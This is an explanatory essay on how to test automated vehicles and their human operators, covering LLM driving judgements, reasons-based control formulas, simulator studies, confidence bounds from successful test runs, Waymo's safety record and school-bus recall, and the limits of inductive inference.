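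The verdict also requires a machine to break a traffic rule. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggested that an automated car should always obey those rules, and on their view the runs without the list produced the right answer. A regulator could reasonably agree even if most good drivers would overtake, because a car company would make the same exception on thousands of roads at once. CARE-Drive's method does not depend on this verdict, because testers could keep the comparisons and replace the cyclist with a case on which almost everyone agrees.

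Suryana and colleagues left out newer models such as GPT-5.2 because of cost and limited access, so their numbers may already be out of date. The three versions of GPT-4.1 ranged from 8 to 30 overtakes with the same instructions, which suggests that results for one model are a poor guide to another.

### Reasons written as formulas

A model like GPT-4.1 decides without showing which reasons it used. Other systems have separate modules, so researchers can write the reasons down and inspect them. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, added such a module to a simulated car facing the same cyclist.

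The module gives the car a score between 0 and 1 for each of three people. A policymaker wants it to stay in its lane, the cyclist wants space and no prolonged close following, and the driver wants to get on. The driver's score, for example, stays at 1 for the first ten seconds spent within 12 metres of the cyclist. After that, if t is the number of seconds spent that close,

driver's score = e^(−0.2 × (t − 10)).

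If any score falls below 0.7, the planner looks for a new path and can lower the penalty for using the forbidden lane. Without the module, the car stayed behind the cyclist and took 35 seconds to reach the end of the road. With it, the driver's score fell below 0.7 after 11.5 seconds, and the car overtook the cyclist and reached the end in 18 seconds.

An inspector could read this module in a few minutes and predict when it would act, which nobody can do with GPT-4.1. But the formulas replace people's reasons with things that are easy to measure. The driver's score depends on a clock, so someone with a free morning gets the same score as someone about to miss a flight. The clock is still a proxy for the driver's reasons, though the researchers chose it openly, which makes it easier to criticise than a hidden one.

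Writing the reasons as formulas also hides moral choices in the numbers. The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2 × d) when the car is d metres over the centre line. A car in the middle of an oncoming lane 3.5 metres wide (d = 1.75) scores about 0.705, which is just enough to pass. Someone who thinks double solid lines mean "never cross" would give that position a zero.

Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, used similar scores to compare four complete paths. Three passed the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap, and the fourth stayed behind. With the three people weighted equally, the small-gap pass ranked first and staying behind ranked last. Small changes in the weights were enough to put a different path first.

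To discourage designers from neglecting anyone, the researchers multiply each path's total by a factor that shrinks as the weights become less equal. For any given set of weights, the factor is the same for all four paths, so it cannot change which path ranks first. Designers can use it to notice that their weights are very unequal, but someone still has to choose the weights.

Both studies show that engineers can build a car that acts on reasons they have specified. The studies are more demonstrations than tests, because the formulas largely determined the results. Formulas also stood in for the policymaker, cyclist and driver, and a real driver might have taken control after five seconds.

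### Drivers who have to correct the car

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, the May 2026 simulator study in which the automation silently steers towards a motorcyclist, included 24 real drivers, aged 23 to 36, from the university. They wore a virtual-reality headset and held a steering wheel that could push back. The car kept to 50 km/h, so they could only steer. On each trip they had to pass nine slower vehicles with oncoming traffic. After one trip without automation, each driver made eight with it, four in each of two control modes.

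In haptic shared control, the driver and the automation turn the wheel at the same time, and the car follows their combined effort. In traded control, the automation stops steering completely when the driver pushes hard enough on the wheel. It gradually resumes once the driver has stopped pushing for more than a second.

The researchers compared the two modes on eight measures of behaviour, and four differed as predicted. Under shared control, drivers reacted sooner to the failure, needed less force, intervened more often and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. The difference in reaction time was large, at 1.33 standard deviations, but some of it may come from how the researchers detected a reaction. In shared control they looked for the driver and the automation pushing against each other, and in traded control they looked for the automation giving up authority. Some of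 the difference in the number of interventions may also come from the measurement. Time to collision was defined the same way in both modes, so its smaller difference of 0.35 standard deviations is more convincing evidence that shared control helped drivers avoid the motorcyclist.

After each trip, the drivers also rated statements such as "I felt that I had sufficient control over the automated vehicle". The researchers had predicted 15 links between these ratings and the drivers' behaviour, and the data supported one. The harder the driver and the automation pushed against each other, the less the driver felt that the car understood them. Another link was significant but opposite to the prediction, with drivers who reacted later feeling more in control. With only 24 similar participants, the study could easily have missed real links, and the researchers present the results as preliminary.

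Even the supported link gives reason for caution about relying on how drivers feel. Drivers felt more understood when the wheel resisted them less, but the car did not understand them. Its automation followed a recorded path and would have steered at the motorcyclist whoever was driving. A company could therefore raise these ratings by softening the steering, without making the car respond to any more facts.

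Interviews with Tesla owners similarly show that people can feel safe even when the car doesn't do what they want. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2024), in *User Perception of Partially Automated Driving Systems*, searched interviews with 99 users of the company's "Full Self-Driving" trial software for remarks about safety and trust. In 13 of the 54 remarks about feeling safe, the car had not done what the user had reason to want. The same was true of all 37 remarks about feeling unsafe.

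Some users who felt safe despite a failure said they could easily take over. One kept a foot near the accelerator in case the car braked for no reason. The software had failed to track this driver's reasons, but the driver and the car together could still respond to them. Suryana and colleagues classified only the car's behaviour, so their table counts a case like this as a failure even if the whole system succeeds.

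### Testing the machine and the operator together

CARE-Drive tests a machine without a driver, and the studies of modular cars use formulas in place of people. In the simulator study, the car's path depended on both the driver and the automation. But the automation could not detect the motorcyclist, so the car could avoid a collision only if the driver acted. None of these experiments can show whether a machine and a person compensate for each other's failures or fail at the same time.

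An experiment on the shuttle could test that by varying three things together. The testers would run each of the four combinations of person and bright jacket from the earlier test with the operator either watching this shuttle or dealing with an alert from another, which gives eight conditions. The configuration would stay fixed, and a computer would randomize the order.

Suppose the software brakes as often as it did in the earlier test. If it stops for a share p of the people in some condition, and the operator stops the shuttle in time for a share q of those it misses, the whole system stops for

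p + (1 − p) × q.

Suppose q is 80% when she is watching, as before, and 10% when she is busy, and that she never stops the shuttle unnecessarily. The system would then brake in this many runs out of 100.

| | Operator watching | Operator busy |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a bright jacket | 100 | 98 |
| Person without a jacket | 88 | 47 |
| Jacket without a person | 90 | 90 |
| Neither | 2 | 2 |

If everyone wore a bright jacket and testers varied only the operator's state, they would conclude that her workload hardly matters. Varying only the jacket, with an attentive operator, would show about 11 fewer stops in 100 for people without one. That difference grows to about 51 when the operator is busy.

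CARE-Drive suggests adding an instruction that ought to make no difference. The control room could ask for shorter log entries in half of the runs. That would double the conditions to 16, but it would show whether a harmless office rule changes how the shuttle drives. The simulator study suggests measuring the operator's reactions the same way in every condition. Testers can also ask her how much control she felt she had, as long as they don't treat her answer as a measure of her actual control.

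The main resource needed is the operator's time, since emergencies have to stay rare. If a person appears in front of a shuttle once per hour, 30 runs in each of the four conditions that include a person would take 120 hours. Twenty operators could cover this in one six-hour shift each. Using several operators is also better because 120 runs with one operator would mostly show how that operator works.

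The testers will need fewer complete runs with a moving shuttle if they first run the software alone, as many times as they like, and save the recordings in which it misses someone. They can then insert those recordings, with any alerts the software gave, into ordinary shifts and count how often operators press the button in time. This measures q in exactly the cases where the system depends on it. They would still need some complete runs, because a recording cannot show whether the operator's command reaches the brakes before the shuttle reaches the person.

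## How much can a finite number of tests show?

Suppose the shuttle stops in all 30 runs with a person in a bright jacket. Those stops could be more than enough evidence or far too little, depending on the logical form of the claim the testers want to establish.

Weak reactivity requires only one possible scenario in which the system acts on a sufficient reason, so one success that meets all four clauses of the definition establishes it. Failures cannot refute it, because even if the shuttle hit 1,000 dummies in a row, it might still have stopped for another one in different light.

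No finite set of runs can verify regular receptivity, because it concerns a pattern across an unlimited range of scenarios, and the pattern might break in one that nobody tried. A single failure does not refute it either, since Fischer and Ravizza allow for mistakes. However, some combinations of results count heavily against it, such as registering one child but not six.

| Claim about the shuttle | One clean success | One failure |
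|---|---|---|
| It stops for a person in at least one scenario | Proves it | Leaves it open |
| It stops for a person in every scenario | Leaves it open | Refutes it |
| It stops for a person in at least 99.5% of scenarios | Leaves it open | Leaves it open |
| It registers people in an understandable pattern | Leaves it open | Usually leaves it open |

With a successful run, testers can prove only the first claim in the table, and almost any shuttle with a working stop button satisfies that claim.

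Testers could not try every picture a digital camera can record, even though the number is finite. A picture of just 10 by 10 black or white dots has 2¹⁰⁰ versions, and checking a billion of them every second would take about 40 trillion years.

### How many runs does a perfect record need?

Testers can still run a random sample of scenarios and work out from the results how often the shuttle might fail in the others. The calculation is simplest when the shuttle passes every test.

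1. Suppose the shuttle fails in a share p of scenarios of some kind. Its chance of succeeding in one randomly chosen scenario is 1 − p.
2. If the runs are independent, its chance of succeeding in all n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ.
3. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If the true failure rate were higher than this, the chance of a perfect record would have been less than 5%. Statisticians call this value the 95% upper limit. For large n it is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

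| Runs, all successful | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 598 | 0.5% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% (1 in 1,000) |
| 29,956 | 0.01% (1 in 10,000) |

A shuttle that stopped in 30 out of 30 tests might still fail to stop for almost one person in ten. To show that a single shuttle meets the 99.5% minimum for children, testers need 598 successful runs. When the hospital bought 19 more shuttles, the minimum rose to 99.975%, which would have required 11,982 successful runs.

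These numbers apply to one type of reason at a time. Six types of reason and three sensor paths make 18 combinations. Ruling out a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each combination would take 53,910 runs in total. At one run every five minutes, day and night, that is about six months of testing.

Requiring a perfect record can also fail a shuttle that exceeds the standard. If a shuttle misses 1 person in 1,000 in each combination, its failure rate is one-fifth of what a 99.5% minimum allows. It has a 55% chance of completing 598 runs without a failure in any one combination, but only about a 1 in 48,000 chance of doing so in all 18. Testers can make the test fairer by doing more runs and allowing some failures. One failure in 947 runs rules out a failure rate above 0.5% with the same confidence as none in 598, and this shuttle would have a 76% chance of doing at least that well in any one combination.

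### Counting miles

The same formula shows how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they rarely kill anyone. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, treats every mile as one run. In 2013, American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles of driving. To show with 95% confidence that its rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to cover 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about 12.5 years to do this. At the time of the report, Google's test fleet had covered about 1.3 million miles.

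A fleet that does have fatal crashes must drive far more miles. If its true death rate were 20% below that of human drivers, it would have to drive about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing, with 95% confidence, that it is safer. That would take the same hundred cars about 500 years. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes less driving. Driving 3.9 million miles without an injury would show that the fleet's rate was no higher than the human rate of 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. But Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not demonstrate safety by test-driving alone before releasing their cars.

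The number of test miles a fleet needs also depends on the human drivers it has to match. *Automated Driving System Safety* (Young, 2020) used a standard based on "Vision Zero", the goal of ending road deaths, and found that fleets in California, the United States and China would need only millions of miles. A fleet in Sweden would need 1.9 billion miles, because human drivers there have so few fatal crashes.

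Real fleets have since grown well beyond a hundred cars. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's taxis had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver. They had 95% fewer crashes involving a serious injury or death than average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, or about three instead of 58. They also had 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 86% fewer that injured cyclists.

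The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) reached a similar conclusion with a different method. For *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), its researchers reviewed crash reports from 2021 to 2024 and selected the crashes that an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 68% fewer such crashes than human drivers. The result ranged from 76% fewer in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where there was little data.

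Together these figures are strong evidence that Waymo's cars have been safer than human drivers in the cities where they operate. But they do not overturn Kalra and Paddock's argument, because Waymo collected most of this evidence by running a taxi service, after the decision to release the cars. Waymo also still considers its mileage too small to judge deaths separately.

People have other evidence of a self-driving car's safety besides its mileage. *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message to a mailing list of safety engineers, describes research that revisited Kalra and Paddock's problem. Since nobody would put a car on the road without taking many precautions first, the researchers asked how much accident-free driving adds to the confidence people already had. They found that confidence after a period of safe driving depends heavily on confidence beforehand.

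Suppose the shuttle either has a hidden fault that makes it miss 1 child in 100, or has no such fault and misses 1 in 10,000. It then stops in all 300 test runs. If the engineers had good grounds to put the chance of a fault at 10% before the tests, they should now put it at about 0.6%. If they had put it at 50%, they should now put it at about 5%. The runs are equally strong evidence in both cases, but the final probability also depends on the starting estimate, which is why "95% confidence" does not mean a 95% probability that the shuttle is safe enough.

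### A good record can hide a wrong reason

Crash rates measure outcomes, and a system can produce good outcomes for the wrong reasons, as the jacket shuttle did in the yard. Suryana and colleagues make this point about the usual evaluations of automated driving. When several manoeuvres would be safe, a collision rate cannot show which considerations led the system to choose one.

In a real case from September 2025, some of Waymo's cars began to stop or slow down for school buses that were showing their stop signals, and then drive past them. Texas law, for instance, requires drivers to stop for such a bus and stay stopped. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. The software had a feature to keep the cars from blocking priority vehicles, including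 school buses. After a release dated 20 August changed how the software predicted what other road users were about to do, it sometimes calculated that the car was in the bus's way. It then treated the bus as a reason to move off and make room, when the bus was actually a reason to stay stopped.

The fault caused no collisions, so it did not appear in the crash statistics. Waymo points out that the cars' sensors could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus. That is a real safeguard, but the law requires drivers to wait because a child may run out from behind the bus too late for anyone to stop. Nobody can tell from a crash rate whether a car waits for this reason or drives past when no child happens to run out.

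Even a count of the buses that the cars passed would not show why they passed them. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a case from January 2026, two months after Waymo updated its software. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus with its stop arms out and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles passed the same bus, and nobody was hurt.

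This violation had a different cause from the earlier ones, although a tally would count them all the same way. In the earlier cases, the software misjudged what to do about a bus. Here, the car stopped and a human worker gave it a false answer. New planning software would not correct the worker's mistake, nor would training workers better have helped the cars that moved off without asking.

### When the arithmetic fails

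The formula for a perfect record assumes that the runs are independent, that the testers drew them at random from the scenarios they care about, and that the configuration stayed the same throughout. Real tests often violate all three assumptions.

Repeated runs of one scenario give evidence only about that scenario. If the shuttle's software is deterministic, playing it the same recording 2,995 times gives the same result every time. Even when the software's answers vary, as GPT-4.1's did about the cyclist, 30 runs of one scene put an upper limit on the estimated failure rate for that scene only.

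Partial repetition is harder to spot. Suppose the testers do 600 successful runs, 30 on each of 20 evenings. The formula gives a limit of 0.5%. But if only the weather matters, and it stayed the same throughout each evening, they have observed just 20 independent cases, and the limit is 13.9%. The testers would have learned more from fewer runs spread over more evenings.

The same problem arises with operators. If 20 operators each stop the shuttle perfectly, up to 13.9% of all operators might still fail to stop it on some runs, no matter how many runs each of the 20 did. Operators also learn and get tired, so a perfect record in the first hour of a shift is not a sample of their performance in the sixth.

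Testers can easily produce as many simulated runs as they want, including dangerous ones. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and put its software in the place of the drivers. In the role of the driver who started the conflict, the software avoided every crash, and in the role of the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of them. Nobody could have learned this by waiting for similar situations on the road. But simulated results apply to the road only if the simulation matches it closely enough. If the simulated rain never hides a child from the scanner, a million successful runs will put a very precise limit on the failure rate in the simulation, but not on the rate in real rain. Testers can check the simulator by repeating a random selection of runs on a track, but if they repeat 30 and all of them agree with the simulator, the two might still disagree in up to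 9.5% of cases.

A software update can make earlier results obsolete. Waymo's published figures combine miles from all the releases its cars have used, and Waymo explains that splitting the miles by release would make the comparisons statistically weaker. It approves each new release through a separate process. Combining the miles is reasonable for measuring the effect of the whole fleet, but it provides little evidence of how the current release would respond to a particular reason.

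A rough calculation shows how little time there is to test a release on the road. According to NHTSA, Waymo's software was driving about two million miles a week in the autumn of 2025. The release with the school bus fault was in wide use for about eight weeks, or roughly 16 million miles. If it had caused no serious injuries in that time, the upper limit on its serious crash rate would have been about 0.19 per million miles, against 0.21 for human drivers in Waymo's comparison. That would only just have been enough to show that the release was better than human drivers before Waymo replaced it.

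The replacement was also a new configuration, so it needed its own evidence. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that in November 2026 NHTSA began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the school bus incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car.

### Why the same results fit many patterns

Even if all the assumptions held, inferring a pattern from the results would raise a deeper problem. In 1955 the philosopher Nelson Goodman illustrated it with an invented word, "grue". Given some future date, a thing is grue if somebody examines it before then and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is green, and therefore also grue. So the same observations fit both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", although these imply different colors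 for the first emerald that a miner digs up after that date.

Goodman argued that we can't dismiss "grue" as artificial just because its definition mentions a date, since whether a definition needs a date depends on which words we start with. Imagine people who grew up with "grue" and its opposite "bleen", which applies to things examined before the date and found to be blue, and to green things not examined before the date. To them, "green" would be the strange word, meaning grue if examined before the date and bleen otherwise. Goodman's own solution was to prefer words like "green" because people have used them successfully in many past predictions.

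The shuttle's results leave the same kind of choice. Suppose the testers have listed ten conditions with two values each, which gives 1,024 combinations, and the shuttle has stopped for a person in 1,000 of them. It might or might not stop in each of the 24 untested combinations, so 2²⁴, or 16,777,216, patterns fit the results. The 1,000 results alone do not favour the pattern "it stops every time" over the others, though the testers will naturally prefer it and may well be right.

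Goodman's solution gives less reassurance about machines than about emeralds. "Person" is a natural category for us because we have relied on it all our lives. The software has learned only from its training pictures, and an orange patch on grey tarmac may be far easier for it to detect than a person is. To us, "stops for people in the yard and for orange jackets everywhere else" sounds as contrived as "grue". The jacket shuttle fits that description because its software relies on jackets and everyone in the yard wears one. Volkswagen's cars had a pattern very like "grue", running cleanly in official tests and not otherwise. Anyone who saw only the test results would have wrongly chosen the simpler pattern, that the cars always ran cleanly.

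More runs of the same kind would not have helped in either case. Testers need runs for which the rival patterns predict different results, such as one with a person who has no jacket. They can never rule out every rival this way, so they also need a justification, independent of the results, for ignoring the rest.

### What allows testers to go beyond the sample?

One justification is that the system's response changes in only one direction. If a shuttle that stops for a child 10 metres away will always stop for one further away, a test at 10 metres covers all longer distances. Testers could then concentrate on the hardest cases, such as the smallest child in the worst light. This assumption is fairly safe for brakes, because extra distance never makes stopping harder, but much less safe for recognition and planning. More light helps a camera until the sun shines into the lens, and reflective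 clothing made pedestrians harder for some cars to detect. In planning, Uber's software in Tempe was programmed to brake less when the danger was greater.

A related assumption is that small changes in a scenario cause only small changes in the response. Suppose the shuttle stops 2 metres short of a child when the sun is 10 degrees above the horizon, and 1.6 metres short when it is at 20 degrees. If one degree can never change the gap by more than 0.1 metres, the shuttle must stop at least 1.3 metres short at every angle in between. Two runs would then cover an unlimited number of scenarios. This assumption can fail because software often sorts objects into categories, and a category can change suddenly. If the software classifies the child as a hedge at 14 degrees, the shuttle may not brake at all.

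Another approach, which engineers call combinatorial testing, is to cover combinations of conditions systematically. It assumes that most failures need only a few conditions to occur together. The following four runs, each with a child in the road, include every combination of values for any two of the three conditions.

| Run | Rain | Operator | Light |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Watching | Day |
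| 2 | None | Busy | Night |
| 3 | Heavy | Watching | Night |
| 4 | Heavy | Busy | Day |

The fourth run would expose the failure of the shuttle whose scanner misses children in heavy rain and whose operator misses them when she is busy. The reduction in runs grows quickly with the number of conditions. For ten conditions with two values each, testing every combination takes 1,024 runs, but six well-chosen runs can include every pair, and 12 can include every set of three.

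The four runs would miss a failure that needs heavy rain, a busy operator and darkness all at once, or one that depends on a condition nobody listed. One run per combination is also weak evidence about a system that fails only some of the time. If the shuttle misses one child in ten in the rain with a busy operator, the fourth run will most likely succeed. Doing each of the six runs for ten conditions 598 times would take 3,588 runs, far fewer than the 612,352 needed to run all 1,024 combinations that often.

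Mathematical proof can cover unlimited scenarios without any sampling. Suppose the shuttle brakes within half a second of registering a child, and slows by at least 3 metres per second every second. At a speed of v metres per second, it stops within

0.5 × v + v² ÷ (2 × 3) metres.

This distance increases with v, so it is greatest at the highest speed, 20 km/h, where it is 7.9 metres. So at every speed up to 20 km/h, the shuttle stops in time for any child it registers at least 8 metres ahead, which no number of test runs could establish.

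But the proof concerns a model of the shuttle. If a wet road reduces the braking to 2 metres per second every second, the shuttle needs 10.5 metres, and the proof no longer applies. The proof also assumes that the shuttle registers the child, which is usually the harder part. Proving that the software registers every child would require a mathematical description of all the camera pictures that show a child, which nobody has. Researchers can prove narrower things about trained software, for example that no change below a certain size to the pixels of a particular picture would alter its classification, but the many pictures this covers are all almost identical to the original.

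Knowing how a system works can also support a conclusion that no set of test results could. Even after 1,000 collisions with cyclists, the side cameras might still have been able to stop the shuttle in some other scenario. The wiring diagram rules this out by showing that no path leads from those cameras to the brakes. By contrast, knowing that one detector handles cyclists from both sides gives us good reason to treat results from the left as evidence about the right.

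Testers most need this kind of knowledge about the parts of the software that were trained on examples and about the operator's thinking, where it is hardest to get. Engineers can also understand each part without foreseeing how the parts will interact. Waymo's cars already had a feature for getting out of the way of school buses before the August release, so its engineers knew about it. According to NHTSA's recall report, the fault appeared only when this feature interacted with the new prediction method.

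The remaining approach is to keep monitoring the system in use, where real scenarios occur in their real proportions and operators are not expecting a test. Kalra and Paddock recommend pilot studies for this reason, along with regulations that officials plan from the start to revise as evidence comes in. Waymo's monitoring detected a car passing a school bus on 22 September 2025, about a week after the faulty release came into wide use. Engineers had identified the cause by the end of October, and all the cars had new software by 17 November.

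Monitoring finds a failure only after the public has been exposed to it, and only if someone is recording the relevant data. A record of crashes would not have shown the school bus fault. Some of the evidence came from outside the company. The Austin school district, where buses carry cameras that film passing cars, alone documented 19 violations. According to IIHS, the federal reporting system is inadequate for continuous monitoring of a much larger fleet. Companies have to report crashes but not miles driven, so nobody can calculate crash rates for Waymo's competitors.

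Monitoring is also very slow for rare events. If a child crouches in front of the shuttle twice a year, collecting the 598 successes needed for the 99.5% minimum would take 299 years. Twenty shuttles would meet such children 20 times as often, but their stricter minimum requires 11,982 successes, which would also take about 300 years. The times match because the authority's target is no more than one collision in 100 years in both cases, and confirming that takes about 300 years without a collision.
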